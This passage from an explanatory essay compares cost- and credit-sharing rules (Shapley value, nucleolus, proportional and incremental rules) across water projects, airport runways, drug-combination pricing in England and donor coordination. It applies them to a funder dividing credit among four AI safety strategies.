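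| By demand | 28.48 | 16.01 | 13.07 | 6.87 | 12.08 | 7.30 |
| Separable costs-remaining benefits | 16.66 | 13.28 | 19.54 | 10.90 | 17.82 | 5.62 |
| Shapley value | 16.94 | 10.71 | 20.01 | 10.37 | 19.18 | 6.61 |
| Nucleolus | 18.32 | 12.06 | 20.35 | 8.61 | 19.49 | 5.00 |
| Weak nucleolus | 18.54 | 12.52 | 20.03 | 9.07 | 19.71 | 3.94 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 18.82 | 12.46 | 20.36 | 8.67 | 19.99 | 3.52 |

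Dividing costs by population or by demand fails badly because neither rule accounts for how expensive each place was to supply. By population, Malmö would pay 13.41 million more than it would alone. Malmö and Helsingborg had many people but also owned the two lake systems that supplied the region, while Ängelholm and Trelleborg had fewer people but were far from the lakes and expensive to reach.

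Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund could supply themselves for 27.26 million, but the engineers' method charges them 29.80 million and the Shapley value 27.69 million, so under either method they subsidise the other three units. Tijs and Driessen explain that the engineers' method fails because it uses only the cost of serving each member alone, everyone together, and everyone except one member, and so ignores groups of intermediate size. There are no such groups among three towns, but there are many among six units. The Shapley value uses the cost of every coalition, but it averages over them, so it can still charge a coalition more than it would cost that coalition to supply itself. All three versions of the nucleolus avoid this problem.

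### When the bill goes up

Partners usually agree on a rule before they know what a project will cost, so the rule also has to work if the cost rises. Young and colleagues tested an overrun of 4 million kronor that left the cost of every smaller coalition unchanged. Kävlinge's charge fell from 5.00 to 4.51 million under the nucleolus, and from 5.62 to 5.46 million under the engineers' method. A rule that lowers one partner's charge when the total cost rises isn't *monotonic*, and it would be hard to defend to the partners who pay more as a result.

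Young uses the Tennessee dams to show how this happens. He first raises their total cost to $515 million and then adds a $3 million overrun. The overrun raises each purpose's separable cost by $3 million, or $9 million in all. That is $6 million more than the increase in total cost, so the remaining cost to be divided falls by $6 million. Power was paying most of that remaining cost, so its share falls by slightly more than the $3 million added to its separable cost, and its total charge drops by $169,000.

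The Shapley value and the weak nucleolus are both monotonic because they divide any overrun equally. In Sweden each unit would pay another 0.67 million. Young and colleagues doubt that an equal split is fair when some partners gain far more than others. The proportional nucleolus divides an overrun in proportion to each partner's savings. Kävlinge, which saves the most, would pay another 1.20 million, and Ängelholm only 0.25 million.

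For this reason Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980), in an earlier version of the study, judged the proportional nucleolus the most attractive of the game-theory methods. They were more cautious in the 1982 version, concluding that no method is best everywhere, though the proportional nucleolus deserves serious consideration, and that the engineers' method may be one of the worst. By 1985 Young preferred the ordinary nucleolus for one-off investments that need a division in the core. He recommended the Shapley value where costs arrive in parts or the partners revise the division regularly. A funder's table of credit is closer to the second case, since new evidence will change it every year.

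Part of the disagreement is unavoidable. A stricter form of monotonicity covers every coalition, not only the full group: if the cost of some coalition rises and nothing else changes, none of its members should pay less. Young proves that with five or more members, no rule can satisfy this and also always choose from the core when the core isn't empty. An example adapted from his proof has five members. These are the costs that matter, and every other group is too expensive to affect the answer:

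| Group | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Everyone | 11 | 12 |

Each member belongs to exactly three of the first five groups, so the charges to those groups sum to three times the total, or 33 before the change. The limits also sum to 33, so every group must pay exactly its limit. The only charges that meet every limit exactly are 0, 1, 2, 7 and 1 for members 1 to 5. After the change, the only possible charges are 3, 0, 0, 6 and 3. Members 2 and 4 pay less, although they belong to both of the groups whose costs went up.

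### Runways and telephone calls

For airport runways, the Shapley value reduces to a rule simple enough to apply by hand. A runway has to be long and strong enough for the most demanding aircraft that uses it. The rule divides the cost of the runway that the smallest aircraft need equally among all landings. It then divides the cost of the first extension equally among the landings by larger aircraft, and so on up to the largest.

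Suppose three aircraft land once each and need runways that cost 6, 9 and 15. All three share the first 6, the larger two share the next 3, and the largest pays the last 6 alone:

Small: 6/3 = 2

Medium: 6/3 + 3/2 = 3.5

Large: 6/3 + 3/2 + 6 = 9.5

The charges sum to 15. Tijs and Driessen credit the rule to two airport economists, Baker in 1965 and Thompson in 1971. Littlechild and Owen (1973) showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* that the rule gives exactly the Shapley value. This follows from Shapley's axioms when each section of runway is treated as a separate cost. The aircraft that need a section are interchangeable, so they split its cost equally. The others are null players, so they pay nothing for it. By additivity, each aircraft's total charge is the sum of its charges for the individual sections.

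Young reproduces charges for Birmingham airport in 1968–69, when eleven types of aircraft made 13,572 landings. Treating every landing as a player would normally create too many coalitions to compute, but the rule takes only eleven divisions. A landing by a Boeing 707 would have cost 162.24 and one by a small Fokker Friendship 4.86. Most of the difference comes from the last section of runway, which only the 22 Boeing landings needed.

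Telephone calls cannot be ranked by size in this way. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) studied how an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk can charge many small users fair rates that cover the whole bill. They applied the Aumann-Shapley credit per dollar described earlier, with calls in place of dollars.

In an invented example, an evening call uses half as much capacity as a daytime call, and x daytime calls and y evening calls cost 20√(x + y/2) dollars. The total for 6,000 daytime and 8,000 evening calls is $2,000. One more daytime call would cost 10 cents and one more evening call 5 cents, so charging marginal cost would recover only half the total. The Aumann-Shapley prices are 20 and 10 cents, which recover the full $2,000, with $1,200 from daytime calls and $800 from evening calls.

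### Methods in use and methods on paper

The agencies that had to send out bills mostly chose simple methods:

| Method | Setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Authority's own formula, with rounding | 16 Tennessee Valley dams | The Authority used it |
| Separable costs-remaining benefits | Reservoirs in the United States and Japan | Water agencies used it |
| Division by population | Swedish water supply | The municipalities chose it |
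| Shapley value and the three nucleoli | Swedish water supply | Researchers calculated them for comparison |
| Runway rule | Airports | Economists proposed it |
| Aumann-Shapley prices | Telephone calls at Cornell University | Researchers used them to set rates |

The telephone case is the best evidence here that anyone put a Shapley method into practice. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) describe it as the first use of such prices, to set billing rates at Cornell, and the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (2009) also treats it as the first application. Littlechild and Thompson's *Aircraft Landing Fees* (1977) suggested rules of thumb for runway charges based on the Shapley value and the nucleolus, but that doesn't show that any airport adopted them. In 1985 Young judged that theory was "still far in advance of actual practice".

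The Swedish choice is the most instructive because the municipalities divided costs by population, a rule that fails the most basic test. Young and colleagues weren't surprised, since every better method needed demand forecasts and cost estimates that were unreliable or didn't exist, whereas nobody could dispute a population count. The rule came into question later, when the region's main project, an 80-kilometre tunnel from a distant lake, became much more expensive, demand grew more slowly than expected, and some municipalities turned out to have more water of their own.

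### The core test for safety strategies

In the running example the members divide a benefit instead of a cost, so the core test is reversed. Each group of strategies should get at least as much credit as the risk it could remove without the others. Technical research and governance can together remove 12 percentage points of risk, and compute controls and coordination can together remove 10. The two pairs would need at least 22 points of credit in total, but all four strategies together remove only 21, so no division passes the test and the core is empty.

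The Shapley values come as close as possible to giving every coalition at least what it could achieve by itself. Research and governance get 8.5 + 3 = 11.5 points, and compute controls and coordination get 6 + 3.5 = 9.5, which leaves each pair half a point short of that amount. No other coalition falls short. Any other division either leaves one of the two pairs more than half a point short or only shifts credit within the pairs.

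The half-point shortfall comes from the dividends that link research and governance to the other two strategies. When strategies interact only in pairs, a group's Shapley values add up to its own worth plus half the sum of the dividends that link its members to outsiders. Here those dividends are +2 for research with compute controls, −1 for research with coordination, −2 for governance with compute controls, and 0 for governance with coordination. They sum to −1, so research and governance together receive half a point less than their own worth. If governance and compute controls overlapped by 1 point instead of 2, the four dividends would sum to zero and the Shapley values would be in the core.

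This also means the nucleolus and the Shapley value agree here. Under the Shapley value, a group and the strategies outside it receive the same amount above or below their own worths. Any change in the shares that helps one side hurts the other equally, so no change can raise the lower of these two amounts. A funder whose experts see only pair interactions therefore doesn't have to choose between the methods.

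An empty core is no reason to drop a strategy, since all four together remove 21 points and the best three remove 17. But however the funder divides the credit, the advocates of at least one pair can truthfully say that their work would have achieved more on its own than it was credited with. If one donor funded research and governance and another funded compute controls and coordination, their separate claims would count 1 point twice.

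Two separate groups of towns can't cause this problem. If A and B build one plant and C builds another, all three have water, so a joint project never has to cost more than the separate ones. A cost problem can still have an empty core for another reason. In one of Young's examples, a service costs 6 for one user, 7 for any two and 11 for all three. If no pair pays more than 7, the three users pay at most 10.5 in total, which is less than the cost of 11. The safety strategies differ from the towns because they all act on the same risk. Research and governance remove 12 points, and the other pair removes 10, only when each pair acts without the other.

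The test also fails too narrowly for a funder to conclude from the panel's numbers that the core is really empty. It compares three estimates, so on the earlier assumptions its error is about 3.5 points, the same as for a pair's interaction.

### What carries over to safety funding

The tests carry over to AI safety funding better than the formulas do. A funder can check whether any group of strategies gets less credit than it could produce alone, or more than the total would lose without it. A funder can also apply the monotonicity test, which says that no strategy should lose credit when the full package turns out to be more effective and every smaller combination stays the same. For example, if new evidence shows that the full package removes 25 points instead of 21, the Shapley value gives each strategy 1 more point. It also helps to choose the rule before anyone knows the results, as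 partners in a dam have to.

The Swedish team could estimate the cost of a water main with a formula because builders had laid thousands of similar pipes. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much AI risk a treaty would remove if there were no technical research. Estimating that is more like estimating the benefits of a dam, which went badly even in the Tennessee Valley. In 1926 the Army's engineers expected the river to carry 17 million tons of freight by 1940, but it carried 2.6 million in 1946.

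The cost of supplying A and B also doesn't depend on what C does. Shubik warns that in other problems a coalition's worth can depend on how the outsiders organise themselves, in which case a single number for each coalition isn't enough. For example, governance might achieve much more if AI developers outside the four strategies compete separately than if they form a bloc to oppose regulation, so the funder has to state which of these they are assuming in each scenario.

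If a cost is known but the benefits aren't, the participants can bid. Young describes a procedure in which each participant offers an amount for being included. The organiser accepts the set of offers with the largest surplus over cost, and those participants pay what they offered. In experiments with the six Swedish units, the bids usually reached the core, or came close to it, within ten rounds. Strategies can't bid, so the procedure doesn't help to divide credit among them, but it could help organisations that want to share a secure computing cluster, since the cluster has a price and its users can say what they would pay. If some of them need only a small part of the cluster, the runway rule would apply directly.

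## How health systems divide the value of combined drugs

A safety funder has to divide a benefit, rather than a cost as the builders of dams and runways did. The closest precedent comes from medicine. Doctors often treat cancer with two or more drugs at once, which may come from rival companies. A health service that pays for drugs according to their benefit then has to decide how much of the benefit came from each.

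Health economists measure that good in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent, such as two years at half the quality of life. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends a new treatment to the National Health Service (NHS) if its extra cost per QALY gained is below a threshold, which was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026.

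### Too expensive at a price of zero

Many combinations add a newer drug (the *add-on*) to one already in use (the *backbone*). Suppose a backbone gives patients two extra years at 80 percent quality, or 1.6 QALYs. At £30,000 per QALY this is worth £48,000, so its maker charges £24,000 a year. An add-on from another company then gives patients a third year, worth another 0.8 QALYs, or £24,000. But patients keep taking the backbone during that year, which costs the NHS £24,000 and leaves nothing to pay for the add-on. If the extra year also brings £1,000 of hospital visits, the combination is not cost-effective even when the add-on is free.

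NICE ran into this problem with pertuzumab, a drug for advanced breast cancer that patients take with two others. NICE's *Assessing technologies that are not cost effective at a zero price* puts the cost at over £125,000 per QALY and notes that, on plausible assumptions, the drug would not have been cost-effective at any price. According to the NICE Decision Support Unit's *Not cost-effective at £0*, the drug substantially improved survival, so NICE delayed its final decision and asked the unit to investigate. The unit reported in 2014.

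The room left for an add-on's price can even be negative. Briggs, Doyle-Connolly and colleagues (2025), in *An Attribution of Value Framework for Combination Treatments*, point out that NICE accepts a higher cost per QALY for some treatments when patients have little time left. NICE may approve a backbone drug at this higher threshold, but the drug may then lengthen patients' lives so much that the combination has to meet the ordinary threshold.

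The Competition and Markets Authority's *Prioritisation statement on combination therapies* (2023) says that since 2017, half of the appraisals of cancer combinations with more than one branded drug ended early or did not find the treatment cost-effective. The drug industry's trade association produced that estimate, and NICE and NHS England confirmed it.

In the example, the two drugs together are worth £72,000, and the NHS would pay that much for the pair. But the backbone came first, and its maker has no reason to lower the price. To get the add-on to patients, someone has to decide how to split the £72,000 between the two drugs.

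### Three rules for one pair

Health economists have proposed three main rules for dividing the value of combined drugs. *Proposal for a General Outcome-based Value Attribution Framework for Combination Therapies* (Towse, Lothgren and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Office of Health Economics in London, compares them using a backbone drug that adds 7 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) alone and an add-on drug that adds 3 alone. In the report's main case, the two drugs together add 9 QALYs.

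The *incremental* rule credits the backbone with the 7 QALYs it produces alone and the add-on with the remaining 2. The *proportional* rule, which Briggs and colleagues recommend in some circumstances, divides the combination's 9 QALYs in the ratio of the drugs' solo effects, 7 to 3. The Office of Health Economics rule credits each drug with the average of what it produces alone and what it adds to the other drug. The table lists the backbone's QALYs first.

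| Rule | Together worth 9 | Together worth 10 | Together worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 7 and 2 | 7 and 3 | 7 and 8 |
| Proportional | 6.3 and 2.7 | 7 and 3 | 10.5 and 4.5 |
| Average | 6.5 and 2.5 | 7 and 3 | 9.5 and 5.5 |

The average rule is the Shapley value for two players. The backbone adds 7 if it comes first and 9 − 3 = 6 if second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6.5. Towse, Briggs and Steuten (2025), in *Pricing combination products*, call the rule an estimate of "average" marginal value. The 2022 report cites no game theory, so it seems to have derived the formula independently.

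All three rules first credit each drug with its solo effect and differ only in how they share the dividend, so they agree when the dividend is zero. When the drugs together are worth 9 QALYs, the dividend is −1. Under the incremental rule, the add-on loses the whole QALY. Under the average rule, each drug loses half, and under the proportional rule, the backbone loses 0.7 and the add-on loses 0.3.

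The average rule gives an answer between the other two only if the backbone is the stronger drug, although Towse and colleagues say it always does. *Unlocking the Value of Combination Therapies* (Kumar, Bray and Steuten, 2024) applies the rules to figures from NICE's appraisals of two melanoma drugs. Compared with an older chemotherapy, the backbone ipilimumab adds 1.41 QALYs, the add-on nivolumab adds 3.08, and both together add 3.60. The backbone gets 1.41 under the incremental rule, 1.13 under the proportional rule and 0.97 under the average rule. The average rule gives it the least because the drugs overlap by 0.89 QALYs and the rule subtracts half of that from ipilimumab, even though it is the weaker drug.

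Towse and colleagues want a rule that divides the whole value and gives the same result whichever drug came first. The incremental rule doesn't meet the second requirement. The proportional rule meets both but has a worse fault, which they also describe. It gives almost nothing to a drug that does almost nothing alone, however much that drug improves the other.

That fault would be serious in AI safety, where some strategies work mainly through others. In the running example, compute controls remove 3 points of risk alone, coordination removes 1, and the two together remove 10. With the other strategies absent, the rules divide the 10 points like this:

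| Rule | Compute controls | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental, compute controls first | 3 | 7 |
| Incremental, coordination first | 9 | 1 |
| Proportional | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Average (Shapley) | 6 | 4 |

Drug combinations usually have smaller interactions than this. Towse, Briggs and Steuten say the evidence suggests that the drugs' effects most often overlap, so the total is less than the sum of the solo effects. Switching between the average and proportional rules shifts only 0.2 QALYs in their standard example, but 1.5 of the 10 points here.

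### Information and bargaining power

The formula Briggs and colleagues recommend depends on whether anyone knows the add-on's solo effect and whether the backbone's maker has the stronger bargaining position. Q_B and Q_A are the solo effects of the backbone and the add-on, and Q_AB is their effect together. The last column gives the result when Q_B is 7, Q_A is 3 and Q_AB is 9.

| Add-on's solo effect | Bargaining power | Backbone's share of the total | Backbone and add-on |
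|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Equal | Q_B / (Q_A + Q_B) | 6.3 and 2.7 |
| Known | Backbone stronger | The larger of Q_B / Q_AB and Q_B / (Q_A + Q_B) | 7 and 2 |
| Unknown | Equal | Q_B / Q_AB | 7 and 2 |
| Unknown | Backbone stronger | [Q_B + p · (Q_AB − Q_B)] / Q_AB | 8 and 1, if p = ½ |

In the second row, the backbone's maker insists on whichever rule pays it more. If the drugs together were worth 15, it would switch from the incremental rule to the proportional one and claim 10.5. In the fourth row, the maker also takes a proportion p of what the add-on contributes. Briggs and colleagues set p at one half for illustration and say that this row describes the most common situation in practice.

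The backbone's maker usually has the stronger bargaining position because its drug already has an approved price and it need not take part in the new appraisal. It may also sell the drug for several diseases at a single price, so a discount for one combination would reduce its revenue from all of them.

Briggs and colleagues offer their formulas as a starting point for negotiation and don't claim they are optimal. The rows on bargaining power may well predict what two companies would agree, but they are a poor model for a funder's table of credit, because being older or having better-known advocates doesn't make a research programme reduce more risk. The rows on missing information are more relevant to safety work.

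### Three drugs and the missing pairs

To extend the average rule to three drugs, Towse and colleagues first restate it for two. The drugs split equally the QALYs that either could produce alone, the more effective drug gets the additional QALYs it could produce alone, and the drugs split any remaining QALYs equally. If the backbone would produce 7 QALYs alone, the other drug 3, and the combination 9, the drugs split the first 3, the backbone gets the next 4, and the drugs split the last 2. The backbone gets 1.5 + 4 + 1 = 6.5 QALYs, as before.

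Now take three drugs with solo effects H_A ≤ H_B ≤ H_C and a joint effect of H_ABC. The rule cuts the total into four pieces:

- H_A, which all three drugs share equally
- H_B − H_A, which B and C share equally
- H_C − H_B, which C keeps
- H_ABC − H_C, which all three share equally.

The rule uses only the solo effects and the total, and it implicitly assumes that a pair of drugs is worth no more than the better of the two. The first three pieces divide H_C exactly as an airport would divide the cost of a runway among three aircraft, so they give the Shapley value of a game in which every group is worth only as much as its best member. The fourth piece appears only when all three drugs are present, so the Shapley value splits it equally. By additivity, the whole rule is the Shapley value under this assumption about pairs. The two-drug rule is exact because with only two drugs there are no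 intermediate groups to make an assumption about.

The assumption can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose drugs A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 3 alone, A and B together are worth 10, each of the other pairs is worth 3, and all three together are worth 12.

| Drug | Alone | Three-drug rule | True Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| B | 2 | 3.83 | 5.17 |
| C | 3 | 4.83 | 2.17 |

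The rule gives C the largest share, although its true share is the smallest. C is the best drug alone, but it adds only 2 to A and B, which already work very well together. The rule happens to give the correct values for the two pairs that include C. The whole error comes from valuing A and B together at 2 instead of 10.

For three drugs, each QALY that a pair produces beyond what its better drug produces alone should add one sixth of a QALY to the credit of each drug in the pair and subtract one third from the other drug's credit. Here, the missing 8 QALYs should add 1.33 each to A and B and subtract 2.67 from C. The ranking is wrong whenever A and B together produce more than 4 QALYs, because B should then get more credit than C.

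A journal article with nearly the same title, by Steuten, Lothgren and colleagues, describes the rule as universal and usable for any number of drugs. It does always produce shares that add up. For the four safety strategies it would need 5 estimates instead of 15, which is tempting, but it would give these points of risk reduction:

| Strategy | Four-player version of the rule | True Shapley value |
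|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| Compute controls | 4.8 | 6 |
| Governance | 4.3 | 3 |
| Coordination | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The rule puts governance ahead of coordination and gives compute controls too little, because it leaves out the 10 points that compute controls and coordination remove as a pair.

Briggs and colleagues handle larger combinations by letting one component be a combination itself. This works better when the pair has its own record. If the backbone of A and B is worth 10, the add-on C is worth 3 alone, and all three together are worth 12, the average rule gives C (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, much closer to its true 2.17. The Owen value uses the same grouping. Companies may well have the figure for A and B, since a successful combination often becomes the backbone for the next add-on.

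### Industry money

Drug companies paid for most of this work. Takeda initiated and funded the original version of the framework by Briggs and colleagues, and three of the 2025 article's authors worked for the company. Amgen commissioned the report by Towse and colleagues, whose authors included employees of Amgen and Ipsen. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) funded the comparison by Kumar, Bray and Steuten.

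The funding matters more for the choice of what counts as fair than for the arithmetic, which anyone can check by hand. Kumar, Bray and Steuten surveyed nine people from drug companies, and two thirds of them ranked the average rule as the fairest. Most ranked the incremental rule as the least fair, although nearly all of them thought it was the easiest to use. No patients or health services took part. Payers might have ranked the rules differently, since a payer can be content with any split if the total price is low enough.

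### What health services and regulators have done

So far, health services have mostly avoided choosing a rule. *Value attribution for oncology combination regimens* (Gaultney, Ollendorf and colleagues, 2025) found that the frameworks for dividing value "remain an academic exercise" and that no payer had used them in a decision. Its authors include employees of Sanofi and the consultancy IQVIA. NICE doesn't divide value between the parts of a combination. Italy comes close to the incremental rule, because it treats the price of a drug it already covers as fixed and prices the second drug by what it adds. France sets a price for the combination according to its added benefit and negotiates with each company separately, without calculating shares.

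A 2022 German law cuts the cost of certain drug combinations by 20 percent. Towse, Briggs and Steuten call such a cut arbitrary, and the earlier example shows why. Taking 20 percent off the backbone's price would leave £14,400 for the add-on that gives patients a third year. But it would also leave £9,600 for an add-on that did nothing, because the backbone alone would cost £38,400 and still be worth £48,000.

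Rival companies that discuss prices risk breaking competition law, so in November 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority announced that it wouldn't prioritise investigations of negotiations that follow a set procedure. The backbone's maker can agree to pay the add-on's maker a "contribution payment" for each patient. The companies may not reveal their confidential NHS prices to each other or agree what either will charge.

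Suppose the add-on in the example has no effect alone. The NHS pays £72,000 for three years of the backbone and nothing for the add-on, and the backbone's maker passes some of the extra £24,000 it earns to the add-on's maker. The incremental rule would set this payment at £24,000, the average rule at £12,000 and the proportional rule at zero. NHS England's *NHS commercial framework for new medicines* supports the procedure and offers companies data on patient numbers, but neither it nor the authority says which amount is right.

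The limits on what companies may discuss are meant to stop them from coordinating prices. *Combination therapies in pharmaceutical markets* (Brekke, Dalen and Straume, 2024), a study with funding from Norway's competition authority, models firms whose drugs compete but are also used together, and finds that prices rise if the firms can coordinate them. The British authority expects little harm of this kind because a company can't raise a price it has already agreed with the NHS.

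Two later changes in England help a little. In 2025 NHS England set out when a company may charge different prices for the same drug in different diseases, which would let a backbone's maker give a discount in one combination without giving it everywhere. The conditions include an unmet medical need and good evidence that a single price would reduce the company's total revenue. In April 2026 the threshold rose to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, following a trade arrangement with the United States, as the House of Commons Library explains. At £35,000, the third year in the example is worth £28,000, which leaves £4,000 for the add-on. That £4,000 will disappear when makers of new backbones set their prices by the new limit. NICE expected the higher threshold to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses a year, out of about 70, across all kinds of treatment.

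It is hard to tell how much any of this has achieved. Pink Sheet's *Has Competition Reassurance Helped Counter Combination Woes In The UK?* analysed NICE data and suggested that the competition statement could be making companies more willing to submit combinations. ABPI's *Patient access to combination therapies* (last reviewed September 2026) says that the statement has helped companies to talk but may not be a complete solution, especially when the backbone is close to losing its patent. Researchers have started to use the frameworks, as in the bowel cancer study *Cost-effectiveness of first-line encorafenib plus cetuximab with mFOLFOX6* (2026), but this differs from a payer using them to set prices.

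The lack of a rule also affects which drugs companies develop. *Challenges in valuing and paying for combination regimens in oncology* (Latimer, Pollard and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 workshop where participants worried that makers of add-ons would develop their own copies of existing backbones to control both prices. According to Towse, Briggs and Steuten, senior figures in the industry say this is already happening. Such copying uses trial patients and research money on drugs that medicine already has. Safety organisations could respond in the same way if a funder credits newcomers only with what they add to established work. For instance, a newcomer could build its own evaluation team instead of improving another organisation's.

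### Parts that nobody tests alone

Briggs and colleagues say the ideal evidence for dividing a pair's value is a trial with three groups of patients, one for each drug alone and one for both. Such trials are rare. Companies develop many add-on drugs only for use in combination and never test them properly alone. Even when a drug has been tested alone, the patients may have been at a different stage of the disease, or the trial may have compared the drug with an older treatment.

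The incremental rule doesn't use the add-on's solo effect, but it gives the add-on the same share as the Shapley value would if the drugs didn't interact. If the backbone is worth 7 QALYs and the combination 9, the add-on gets 2, which is its Shapley value only if it would also be worth 2 alone. If it would be worth 3 alone, its Shapley value is 2.5, and if it would be worth nothing alone, 1. Each QALY of error in the assumed solo effect changes the add-on's share by half a QALY.

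Towse and colleagues would fill the gap by asking experts. In one method, each expert spreads a fixed number of chips over a row of possible values, putting more on the likelier ones. Towse and colleagues also suggest working out how much money a wrong split could cost the add-on's maker, to see whether a solo trial would be worth paying for. The company representatives surveyed by Kumar, Bray and Steuten thought that consulting experts would be laborious and that rival manufacturers might not trust the result.

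A safety funder has far less evidence than a drug company, which often lacks only one of the three numbers for a pair. The nearest thing to a solo trial of a safety strategy is the record of the years when researchers worked on AI safety but there were hardly any laws on advanced AI, controls on chips or agreements between developers. AI systems were much weaker then, so this record has the same flaw as an old drug trial in a different group of patients.

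Since the funder has to rely on experts anyway, it has little reason to leave out the pairs to save effort. With four strategies, a one-point error in a strategy's solo estimate moves its share by a quarter of a point, while the same error in a pair's estimate moves each member's share by only a twelfth of a point. But a formula that fills in a missing pair can be wrong by much more than one point. The rule that values a pair at the value of its better member would put compute controls and coordination at 3 points instead of 10. That is an error of 7 points, compared with the 2 assumed earlier for an expert's estimate. If the panel has time for only a few pairs, it should start with those that have a clear mechanism linking them, such as chip counting and treaties.

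## Splitting the bill among several donors

Donors who fund the same safety work are in a similar position to two companies whose drugs work together. The effect of each gift depends on the others, and someone has to divide both the credit and the cost. Here the players are the donors, and v(S) is the good done when only the donors in S give.

### A joint project or two separate ones

Sempere opens *Shapley values* with an example he credits to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and is worth 15. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 each.

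If Alice and Bob fund P together, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P would fail if either withdrew. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual impact of 10. Donors who want the largest counterfactual impact will therefore choose P and achieve 15 in total instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for the separate projects, so donors who want the largest Shapley value will choose Q and R, which achieve more in total.

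Part of the trouble is that Alice gets 15 by assuming her $1,000 would otherwise do nothing. If she moved it to Q while Bob stayed with P, the total would fall from 15 to 10, so she is right to stay, and so is Bob. But if they had started with Q and R, neither would have had a reason to move to P on their own. Two donors who reason correctly about their own choices can still get stuck at 15, because reaching 20 requires them to move together.

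Sempere also worries about a donor who waits. If Alice holds back until Bob has paid his half, she can treat his gift as fixed and claim credit for all 15. Under the Shapley value, she gets credit for 7.5 whether she pays first or last.

### Gifts that attract or displace other gifts

A gift has *leverage* when it draws in someone else's money. *Funging*, from "fungible", happens when a gift displaces money that another donor would have given. Sempere illustrates both with the example of the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets.

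In the leverage example, AMF spends $1 million on nets, and this persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as good. In the funging examples, Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) would have spent $500,000 on nets if AMF had spent nothing. Once AMF commits its $1 million, DFID either spends its money on something half as good or has no other use for it. The table gives values in thousands of dollars' worth of nets, with AMF first in each pair.

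| Case | AMF alone | Other donor alone | Both | Counterfactual impacts | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates joins in | 1,000 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,200 and 400 | 1,100 and 300 |
| DFID moves to something half as good | 1,000 | 500 | 1,250 | 750 and 250 | 875 and 375 |
| DFID has no other use for the money | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 and 0 | 750 and 250 |

Leverage makes the two gifts complements and funging makes them substitutes, so the counterfactual impacts add up to more than the total impact in the first row and less than it in the others. In the first row, AMF's Shapley value includes half of the improvement in how Gates uses its money. If Gates's alternative had been as good as nets, AMF would get no credit for attracting the gift.

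In the last row, DFID gets credit for $250,000 worth of nets because it would have paid if AMF hadn't, even though it bought no nets and did nothing else with the money. A donor could get the same credit by falsely claiming that it had been about to give. In the leverage case, AMF has an incentive to make Gates's alternative look worse, since that raises AMF's credit. Nobody can check either claim against financial records.

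Funders sometimes use matching offers to attract money from other donors. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund let applicants take money as matching pledges, at rates such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars for each outside dollar. Applicants who did so were evaluated more favorably, because the algorithm counted the outside money needed to claim the pledge. That boost makes sense only if the outside donors wouldn't have given to AI safety anyway. If they would have given to another safety group, the pledge only moved their money within the field.

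Donors also have to know which measure an organisation uses. Sempere imagines that saving a life takes four parties, all of them necessary, who spend $5,000 each. Saving a life then costs $5,000 by counterfactual impact and $20,000 by Shapley value. If all four must spend again to save another life, $20,000 is the right figure. If three of them have already done work that will serve for many lives, such as researching the charity, saving the next life costs $5,000. A group that reports the larger figure will look four times as expensive as an identical group that reports the smaller one.

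### Donors who follow their own shares

Sempere advises each donor to maximise their own Shapley value per dollar. This fails for substitutes, as with the duplicate grant, and it can also fail for complements. His informal proof treats every dollar as a separate agent and assigns dollars first to the project with the highest Shapley value per dollar, then to the next highest, until the money runs out. But a dollar's Shapley value depends on where the other dollars go, so the projects have no fixed ranking.

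Project P is still worth 15 and needs both Alice and Bob, so each gets a Shapley value of 7.5 for joining. This goes wrong if Alice has an alternative worth more than 7.5, because she then leaves the project.

| Alice's alternative | Bob's alternative | Best possible total | Total after Alice leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20, separately | 20 |
| 8 | 8 | 16, separately | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 15, together | 10 |
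| 8 | None, because he is committed to P | 15, together | 8 |

Her rule works perfectly when the two donors have equally good alternatives, because half of 15 is then less than her alternative exactly when 15 is less than both alternatives combined. If Bob has already committed his money to P, she would still leave P under this rule, which would raise her own credit by 0.5 but nearly halve the good done. The rule also fails when Bob is free to choose but has only a poor alternative.

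A better version of the rule includes each donor's alternative in the value function, as Sempere does for the bed nets. In the last row, Alice alone is then worth 8 and Bob alone 0. Her Shapley value is (8 + 15)/2 = 11.5 if she joins P and (8 + 8)/2 = 8 if she leaves, so she now stays.

This version can't lead Alice to the worse option, because her choice changes what the full group achieves but not what any smaller group could have achieved. Each of n donors arrives last in one nth of the orders, so a change of Δ in the total changes every donor's Shapley value by Δ/n. Here the totals are 15 and 8, a difference of 7, so her share differs by 3.5. She could have compared the totals at the start without calculating any shares.

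Even under the improved rule, donors who are stuck still have to agree to move. In the original example, if Bob stays with P, Alice should stay too under this rule, and the pair remains at 15.

### Parfit's rescuers

The philosopher Derek Parfit had examined this kind of reasoning decades earlier, in a chapter called *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*. He criticized the "share-of-the-total" view, under which each person who helps produce a benefit should count an equal part of it as their own.

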